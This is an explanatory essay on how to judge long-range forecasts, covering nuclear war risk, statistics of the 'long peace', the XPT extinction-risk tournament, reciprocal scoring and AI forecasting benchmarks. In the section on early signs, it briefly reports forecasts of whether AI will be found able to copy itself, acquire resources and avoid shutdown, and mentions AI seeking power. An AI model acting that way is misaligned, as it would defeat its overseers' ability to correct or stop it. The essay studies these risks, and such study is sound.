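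This group exaggerated at least one measurable nuclear danger, so it may have exaggerated the risk of attack too. The evidence for this is weak, because among the forecasters Tetlock questioned in 1997, those who expected more proliferation were no more likely to expect nuclear war. Lugar also warned that his survey wasn't a scientific poll. He chose experts whose opinions he respected, and none of them thought their country spent too much on stopping proliferation.

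Higher forecasts become testable if they apply for enough years. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin told a congressional hearing that the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year was 20%, or perhaps 10%. The blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) objected that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years, and put the probability about ten times lower. If the risk had stayed at 20% a year, the chance of getting through the next 19 years without an explosion would have been 1.4%, compared with 68% at 2% a year. But Garwin's figure was only for the following year. His 20% did only slightly worse than the blog's 2% for that year, because there was no explosion and the two forecasts had given that outcome chances of 80% and 98%.

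### Who was right in 1997?

When Tetlock asked about proliferation and borders in 1997, he also asked the 34 forecasters how likely it was that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Proliferation experts averaged 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the other forecasters averaged 13% and 18%. By 2022 the experts had the better scores, but Tetlock and colleagues calculated what the scores would have been if a nuclear war had broken out.

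| Nuclear use by 2022 | Experts' Brier score | Non-experts' Brier score | Experts' logarithmic score | Non-experts' logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| First use between 1997 and 2007 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 3.21 | 2.63 |
| First use between 2007 and 2022 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 1.45 | 1.29 |

The ranking had to reverse in both imaginary histories because, when a question has only one outcome, whoever gave the event a lower probability scores better if it doesn't happen and worse if it does. Tetlock and colleagues call this a logical truth that no later study could overturn. The experts' better score is thus very weak evidence that they understood nuclear war better. They gave 25 years without nuclear war an 89% chance and the others gave it 82%, so the outcome was only 1.09 times as likely under the experts' forecast.

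The same caution applies to their finding that the forecasters with the best scores tended to think that nuclear deterrence was robust and that the Cold War had few close calls. Those forecasters had given lower probabilities of war, so they were bound to score better when no war occurred.

The experts' longer forecasts were almost the same as the non-experts'. The experts gave a 29% chance of nuclear use within 50 years and 40% within 100, and the non-experts gave 30% and 42%. Converted to yearly risks, the experts' four averages are all between 0.5% and 0.7%, while the non-experts' fall from 1.4% over ten years to 0.5% over a century. It's more likely that the non-experts didn't raise their forecasts enough as the period grew than that they expected the world to become safer. This is a common mistake, which Tetlock and colleagues also found in the answers on proliferation and borders. Since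 the two groups nearly agree about the century to 2097, knowing which did better up to 2022 can't improve an estimate of the risk over that century.

### Ukraine and China

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 prompted a burst of public forecasts about nuclear risk. In October of that year Samotsvety, the group that had also forecast MATH scores for Steinhardt, gave a 16% chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. The physicist Max Tegmark put the chance of an imminent global nuclear war at one in six. The two probabilities are nearly equal, although a global nuclear war should be much less likely than a single use in Ukraine. Yet both forecasts have a Brier score of about 0.03, because neither event happened.

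Hellman's claim that the world was playing Russian roulette every year the war continued is a little easier to test. The war went on for at least another three years, and the chance of surviving three rounds with a six-chamber revolver is 58%. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of surviving three years is 97%, so survival favours the 1% figure by less than 2 to 1. Foreign governments also warned Russia against using nuclear weapons. If those warnings worked, the danger may have been as high as the forecasters said at the time.

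A set of forecasts about less drastic events could be more informative. For Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, professional forecasters on Metaculus estimated the chances of several events before 2028:

| Event | Median forecast |
|---|---|
| Chinese troops fight in contested territory, with at least five deaths | 27% |
| Air or naval incident between China and the US with military deaths | 19% |
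| Chinese nuclear test | 8% |
| China abandons its promise not to use nuclear weapons first | 5% |

These questions can resolve early only if the event happens, so the set can't be scored fairly until January 2028. If the events are independent, the forecasts imply about a 52% chance that none of the four will happen, so that outcome would not show that the forecasts were too high.

They also gave a 20% chance that the US would build a neural network into its nuclear command systems by 2028, and 15% for China. These forecasts depend on secrecy as well as technology, because the question counts only what credible public reports reveal by 2038. One forecaster thought China was more likely than the US to do it, at 70% against 60%, but much less likely to be found out. Multiplying these figures by the forecaster's chances of disclosure gives about 10% for China and 21% for the US. If the answer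 in 2038 is "no", the country may still have built one in by 2028 without being found out.

### Near misses

There have been no nuclear wars to count in these eighty years, and near misses are an uncertain substitute. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Nobody can say how close this came to a war, and the same is true of the 1962 incident with the submarine captain.

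The peaceful outcome is evidence against the claim that there were many such incidents and that each was very dangerous. If there were ten independent close calls, each with a 25% chance of leading to nuclear use, the chance that all ten would end peacefully is under 6%. If each had a 5% chance, it is 60%. The record therefore favours the lower figure by more than 10 to 1. It doesn't help us distinguish ten close calls at 5% from two at 25%, because the chance of peace is nearly the same in both cases.

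People's general views also affect what they count as a close call. Tetlock and colleagues found that the more robust people thought deterrence was, the less they believed that the Cold War superpowers had come close to nuclear war (a correlation of −0.79). A forecaster who uses near misses to estimate how fragile deterrence is may therefore be reasoning in a circle, having picked the near misses based on an existing belief about its fragility.

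### Only survivors can look back

The whole argument from survival faces an objection. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, then anybody who examines the record will find no nuclear war in it, however high the risk was. In that case, nobody can tell from the record whether the world was safe or lucky.

How much this matters depends on how often a nuclear war would leave nobody to look back. Call that chance *e*, and let *S* be the chance of 81 years without nuclear use. The chance that a person who is alive to check will find a clean record is then

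$$\frac{S}{1-e(1-S)}$$

When *e* is 1, this chance is 100% at any level of risk, so on this reasoning the record is useless as evidence. But the XPT forecasts suggest that *e* is far smaller. The nuclear experts' median forecast for extinction was about 7% of their median for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, and the superforecasters' was about 2%. With *e* at 7%, the chance of a clean record at a yearly risk of 5% rises only from 1.6% to 1.7%. Even if half of all nuclear wars killed everyone, the chance would be 3.1%. Most possible uses of nuclear weapons, such as a strike on one army or an exchange between India and Pakistan, would leave many people alive to look back at the record.

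Even when *e* is 1, philosophers disagree about whether the objection works. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. She could not have noticed anything if they had hit her, but she can still reasonably suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, people who survive a century may treat that as evidence that it was less dangerous than they feared.

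### A risk that changes

The more serious weakness is the assumption that *p* stays the same. Suppose the Cuban Missile Crisis carried a one-in-three chance of nuclear war, the lower end of Kennedy's estimate, and each of the other 80 years carried a 0.2% chance. The chance of 81 years without nuclear war is then about 57%, the same as with a steady risk of 0.7% a year. The record fits both histories equally well, but next year's risk is more than three times as high under the steady rate.

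The record is even less useful for detecting a recent change in risk. If the risk jumped to 5% a year four years ago, the chance of getting through those four years without nuclear war was still 81%. The number of nuclear powers has risen from one in 1945 to nine, and the number of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Counting all 81 years equally assumes that the effects of such changes roughly cancelled out, while counting only the years since the Cold War leaves less than half of the data.

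### Has war itself become less likely?

Most routes to a nuclear war begin with a conventional war, and conventional wars are common enough to study statistically. Historians call the lack of huge wars since 1945 the "long peace". In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether this peace could be luck. He concluded that it would have to last another 100 to 140 years to differ statistically from chance.

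*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) describes the test, which uses data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Clauset called the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, "large". There were 19 large wars between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. He then simulated many alternative histories by keeping the date of each war but drawing its size at random from the sizes of all 95. About 62% of these histories contained a period of 64 years with five or fewer large wars, even though nothing in the simulation made war less likely over time.

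Long periods without a very large war are normal because war sizes vary so much. If people's heights were distributed like war sizes, with the same average as now, most Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring Americans one by one would record long runs of short people, and would be wrong to conclude that no very tall people were left.

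Clauset ran the simulation forward, with a new war every 1.91 years on average, to see how long the post-war peace would have to last before it looked unusual. If large wars continued at the post-war rate of one every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years for 95% of the simulated histories to have more large wars than that. With no large wars at all after 2003, it would have happened a few decades sooner, but Russia's war in Ukraine has ruled out that scenario.

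Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the Decline of War*, replied that failing to prove a change doesn't prove that nothing changed. Two of the 362 wars in their data that began before the end of 1945 were world wars. If every later war had the same chance of becoming one, the chance of none in the 212 wars since then is about 31%. After another 212 wars, the chance of none in all 424 would be about 10%. The evidence for a change builds up gradually, and it doesn't suddenly become much stronger when that chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

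Spagat and van Weezel also changed the test by dividing deaths by world population, starting the peace in 1950 rather than 1945, and adding civil wars. With all three changes, they could reject the idea that war sizes had stayed the same. Clauset objects to the first change because world population has grown so fast that dividing by it nearly always makes violence appear to decline. Spagat and van Weezel answer that the share of people killed is what matters to somebody who wants to know their own chance of dying in a war. They accept that both results can be true, since wars could have become less deadly per person without becoming smaller.

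Other statisticians looked for a break without choosing its date beforehand. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, used the whole distribution of battle deaths in wars between states and found that 1950 was the most likely date. That date is uncertain, since an earlier version of the analysis, described in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, pointed to 1965, and Hjort told the research magazine Apollon that it could also have been 1945. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for several breaks and found them around 1910 and 1950, with others in the 1830s and in 1994. Two groups using different methods agree on about 1950, which makes a real change more believable than Clauset's test alone suggests.

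Even if the change is real, the risk of the very largest wars remains uncertain. In Clauset's model, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43% per century, or about 0.6% a year, but that assumes nuclear deterrence has made no difference. Spagat and van Weezel point out that the data would fit equally well if wars with more than 5 million battle deaths had become extremely rare after 1945. No war since then has come close to that size, so the battle-death records can't show which is true. Nautilus quotes Clauset as saying that a model that included who fought, where and why might give an answer sooner.

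## How can a forecast be judged before its outcome is known?

One way to judge a forecast before its outcome is known is by the accuracy of the forecaster's earlier predictions. The XPT, a 2022 tournament on existential risk, allowed a test of this method because the same people answered short-range questions and estimated the risk of various disasters by 2100. After 38 short-range questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their long-range estimates. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

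The most accurate participants didn't consistently give high or low estimates, so listening only to them wouldn't settle the argument about AI or nuclear war. But this doesn't show that short-range skill is useless for long-range forecasting. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to tell good forecasters from lucky ones. The XPT had only 38, and several depended on the same improvements in language models.

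Luck in the scores makes real correlations look weaker. If luck accounts for half of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 will look like 0.14 on average, which is just below the threshold of about 0.15 for statistical significance with 169 participants. The participants were also similar in skill, which makes any link harder to find, just as comparing only professional basketball players would understate how much height matters in basketball.

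The difference in lead times is an even bigger problem, because the resolved questions covered at most about three years and the risk estimates cover 78. When more questions resolve in 2030, the institute will check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about 2100. That will be a better test, but it will still leave a gap of 70 years.

### A gap that debate did not close

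These are the XPT's median estimates for 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

(The first two rows give the answers of AI experts, and the last two those of all the experts.)

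The AI experts thought extinction caused by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Four months of debate hardly narrowed the gap. Some participants later blamed the format, noting that the superforecasters and experts had already been working for months when they met, and that nobody had to keep posting. Others thought written comments were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions, or that belonging to a team had made people stubborn.

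The experts' figure doesn't represent the views of AI researchers in general. Only 32 of the experts specialised in AI. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. But the superforecasters' figure isn't clearly better, since they had underestimated AI progress even more than the experts.

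Ordinary prizes also work badly for questions about extinction. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting the end of humanity, so a forecaster who cares only about money should always say 0%. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organisers therefore paid mostly for other things, such as persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller disasters and correct guesses about what other participants would say.

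### Predicting other forecasters

Paying people to guess one another's forecasts may sound like an invitation to follow the crowd. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argued that it can instead reward honest work on questions that nobody can check. Their method has three steps:

1. Recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate with each other.
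2. Ask everyone to predict the median forecast of the other team.
3. Pay each person more the smaller the squared gap between their answer and that median.

Suppose the five members of one team put the risk of some disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, 6% and 10%, so their median is 3%. Someone on the other team who said 4% is off by one point and has a penalty of 1, while someone who said 9% is off by six points and has a penalty of 36. The organisers can pay them that day, even if the disaster could happen at any time until 2100.

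If a forecaster expects the other team to be careful and unbiased, her best guess of that team's median forecast is her own best estimate of the truth. But the teams could also agree on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they agree, nobody can gain by changing their answer alone, even if it is a poor one. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they have to do it too, because they can win only by matching her.

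The method also discourages people from using information that the other team may not have. To address this, Karger and colleagues propose using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the whole team has a 0.5% chance of missing it. The organisers can also keep the teams anonymous to make it harder for friends to agree on answers.

To test whether the incentive works, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten things for 30 June, including COVID cases, the weather and oil prices. They randomly assigned people to three groups, each with a different rule for awarding $100 prizes. In the first group, the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters. In the second, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, they went to people drawn at random.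 The error scores below are in standard deviations, and lower is better.

| Group | People | Median error score |
|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

Prizes for matching superforecasters produced almost the same accuracy as prizes for forecasting the outcome itself, and both clearly beat random prizes. On a second measure, which also used the ranges people gave, prizes for matching superforecasters did slightly worse than accuracy prizes (−0.51 against −0.61), a statistically significant difference.

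The questions were about outcomes less than four weeks away, so the experiment is evidence that the incentive makes people try harder, but not that it improves forecasts for 2100. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the experiment didn't quite test reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters were competing to predict real outcomes rather than the participants' answers.

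A bigger weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it can't detect an error everyone shares. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 thought there was a 50% chance that AI would reach gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, but expected the other team's median to be 2%. If she was right about the other team, she would have received a reciprocal penalty of 0.23 for saying 50% and none for saying 2%. When AI reached gold level, the Brier scores would have been 0.25 for 50% and 0.96 for 2%, so reciprocal scoring would have rewarded her for giving the worse forecast. Choosing people with good records wouldn't have prevented this, because the superforecasters themselves were almost certain that AI wouldn't reach gold level by then.

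In the XPT, the participants who best predicted other participants' forecasts also gave the lowest probabilities of AI catastrophe. This is weak evidence for the low estimates, because skill at predicting people may not go with skill at predicting events, and participants who predicted events more accurately did not tend to give lower probabilities.

### What would change your mind by 2030?

Another approach is to look for early signs. A forecaster gives one probability of catastrophe by 2100 if some event happens by 2030, and another if it doesn't. Once 2030 arrives, everyone can see which probability applies. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* calls for "probative" questions, whose answers would be very informative about the larger risk.

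Conditional forecasts don't show what causes what. Karger and colleagues describe a forecaster who thinks masks save lives but expects governments to require them only when a pandemic is severe. She might correctly predict more deaths with a mask mandate than without one. To avoid this problem, they asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters to assume that the US introduced a policy immediately and that everything else stayed the same. The teams forecast COVID deaths under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody could observe these alternative histories, so the exercise demonstrates the method but doesn't prove that the forecasts were right.

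A sign can be useful for predicting an AI catastrophe without being a cause of one. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people to look for such signs in an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree. Eleven were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI risk, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism movement.

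The sceptics and the concerned participants spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. The typical sceptic worked for 80 hours and the typical concerned participant for 31. Both groups estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse so severe that, for example, the population would stay below a million for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

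Even the small convergence wasn't all due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

One of the most informative questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, and said that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1%. Bayes' rule shows what that implies. If *C* is the catastrophe and *E* is the finding, then

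$$P(C \mid E) = P(C) \times \frac{P(E \mid C)}{P(E)}$$

To get from 0.1% to 1%, the fraction has to be 10. The sceptics must therefore think that the finding has a 10% chance in futures that end in catastrophe, compared with 1% overall. If METR hasn't reported such a finding by 2030, the estimate becomes

$$0.1\% \times \frac{0.90}{0.99} = 0.091\%$$

So the sceptics would change their minds a lot if the finding came, but they were 99% sure it wouldn't. If it didn't, they would hardly change their minds.

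Suppose a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and thinks there is a 25% chance that a study will produce a particular finding. She would raise her estimate to 28% if it did and lower it to 24% if it didn't, so her expected estimate is still 25%, as it should be. A sceptic thinks the finding almost certainly won't appear, so he expects her to move to 24%. She expects his estimate to rise by about 0.2 percentage points on average. Each expects the other to move closer to their own view.

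The best question in the real study would shrink the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about economic effects and many measures of AI capability were even less useful. Evidence that would persuade the concerned group would often not persuade the sceptics, and vice versa. The concerned group cared most about research on aligning AI with human aims, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

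Still, for at least half of the people in each group, at least one question was 5–10% as informative or more, compared with learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The institute illustrates this with a concerned person who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance and some other event a 20% chance. Her estimate of the catastrophe would fall to 6.2% if the event happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The event would be about five times as likely in a future without the catastrophe as in one with it.

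The answers to several questions could also change a forecast more than the answer to any one of them. Ten independent events that each doubled the odds of catastrophe would multiply those odds by about 1,000. But events such as AI copying itself and AI seeking power would probably happen together, and the institute doesn't know how closely they are linked.

Both groups expected AI to exceed human performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

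The remaining disagreement is about speed, and participants based their views on different precedents. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Unless something drastic happens first, we can learn little from observations up to 2030 about which precedent fits AI.

### Is it 1% or one in a million?

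Many people find very small probabilities difficult to express. In a survey of the public for the XPT, asking for the risk of extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages lowered the estimates by a factor of about a million. The odds version also showed people examples of very unlikely events, which may have had more effect than the odds format. Whatever caused the drop, estimates that depend this much on how the question is asked are weak evidence of what people believe.

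Superforecasters and experts are more used to probabilities, so the wording should affect them less. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two groups' estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. The survey doesn't show how large the effect is for either group.

Scoring does little to encourage precision in these forecasts, because the Brier score is nearly the same for different small probabilities, and the logarithmic score still can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

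Comparing a risk with something familiar can help people estimate it. For example, forecasters can be asked whether human extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than getting ten heads in a row from a fair coin, which has about a 0.1% chance. If they say less likely, they can then be asked to compare it with fourteen heads in a row, which has a 0.006% chance. After a few such questions, they have a range without thinking in decimals. The first comparison may influence later answers, so organisers should start different people with different comparisons.

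Another way to forecast an event is to estimate each step that could lead to it and multiply the estimates, as Hellman did for nuclear war, but small errors then multiply too. If a forecaster overestimates each of five steps by 50%, the final figure will be about 7.6 times the correct one.

Researchers can test these methods on rare events that happen often enough to count, such as accidents or extreme weather, but they need many such events. Even if someone's 1% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, there is a 5% chance that none of 300 independent events will happen. For 0.1% forecasts, there is the same chance that none of about 3,000 will happen. Such a test could identify people who handle small probabilities well, but they might still know nothing about AI or nuclear weapons.

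### Can AI forecast better than people?

AI systems can answer thousands of questions, which makes their skill much easier to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests them on market questions, taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and dataset questions, which are about figures such as share prices and economic statistics. The dataset questions have lead times from seven days to ten years (*ForecastBench*, 2024).

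In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of large language models. In July 2026, the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines several models' forecasts.

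Indistinguishable scores aren't necessarily equal, and the human scores came from one set of forecasts that 39 superforecasters made in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected to comparing AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts made two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

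On the market questions, forecasters also see the market's own probability, which is a strong hint. In the pseudonymous analysis *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score someone would get by copying that probability. Higher scores are better, and always saying 50% scores about 50.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the market price | 51.5 |
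| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The models' apparent skill came almost entirely from the price. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the price they were shown, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi AI and the superforecasters were significantly better without the correction, which is arguably the right test for them because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

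AI has also done well on Metaculus. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, says such victories are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

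All these results come from short-range forecasts. The questions in the Metaculus Cup resolve within a season. The Cassi AI entry on ForecastBench is dated 10 May 2026, so its forecasts were less than ten weeks old when the institute announced its result on 16 July. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest lead times. The first ten-year forecasts won't be due until 2034.

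The subjects of the test questions matter too. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out that ForecastBench includes questions about chess players' ratings, and that Metaculus's series for AI systems includes some about podcast rankings. A system that predicts these well may not be especially good at forecasting nuclear war. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the institute found about a year earlier that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, the kind used to look for early signs of catastrophe.

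AI forecasters also seem to underestimate AI progress, as people do. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year, shortly before OpenAI claimed its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help, because the forecaster just raises all its estimates without working out the consequences.

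### Testing AI on the past

Researchers could avoid waiting for the outcome by using a hindcast, a forecast of events that have already happened. In 2026, they could ask an AI system to forecast the world of 2016 from the information available in 2006, and score the forecast immediately. But a language model's training data probably includes what happened. If the model gives Brexit a 90% chance "from 2006", that estimate may come from text about the referendum rather than from forecasting. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't remove what it learned from them.

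A safer test uses only events from after the model's training data ends. But developers don't always know that date exactly, and *AI forecasting in 2026* lists confusion about it as one possible source of leaks. Search is another, because a search engine can list a web page under its original date even if somebody has since added the outcome.

*AI forecasting in 2026* reviews a hindcast in which an AI system scored 0.108 and superforecasters scored 0.111. The outcome had leaked into 1.65% of the system's search results. At that rate, reading 20 independent results for a question gives about a 28% chance of seeing at least one leak. The system also forecast 64 live markets, where leaks were impossible, but that was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's.

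A question written after the event can reveal its answer. Someone writing questions today about 2016 is more likely to ask whether Britain will leave the European Union than whether Denmark will, because only Britain left. A model could learn to answer "yes" to unusual questions without any information about politics. Researchers can avoid this by using questions that people wrote at the time.

AI companies already run hindcasts to improve their systems, by giving them only old data to search. This limits what the system can look up, but doesn't remove what the underlying model learned in training, although Hindustan Times describes it as wiping the bot's memory. For a clean long-range test, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text from before a date such as 1990 and ask it about 2000 and 2015. That model would have much less text to learn from than a current one, so if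 it failed, nobody could tell whether the future was unpredictable or the model was weak.
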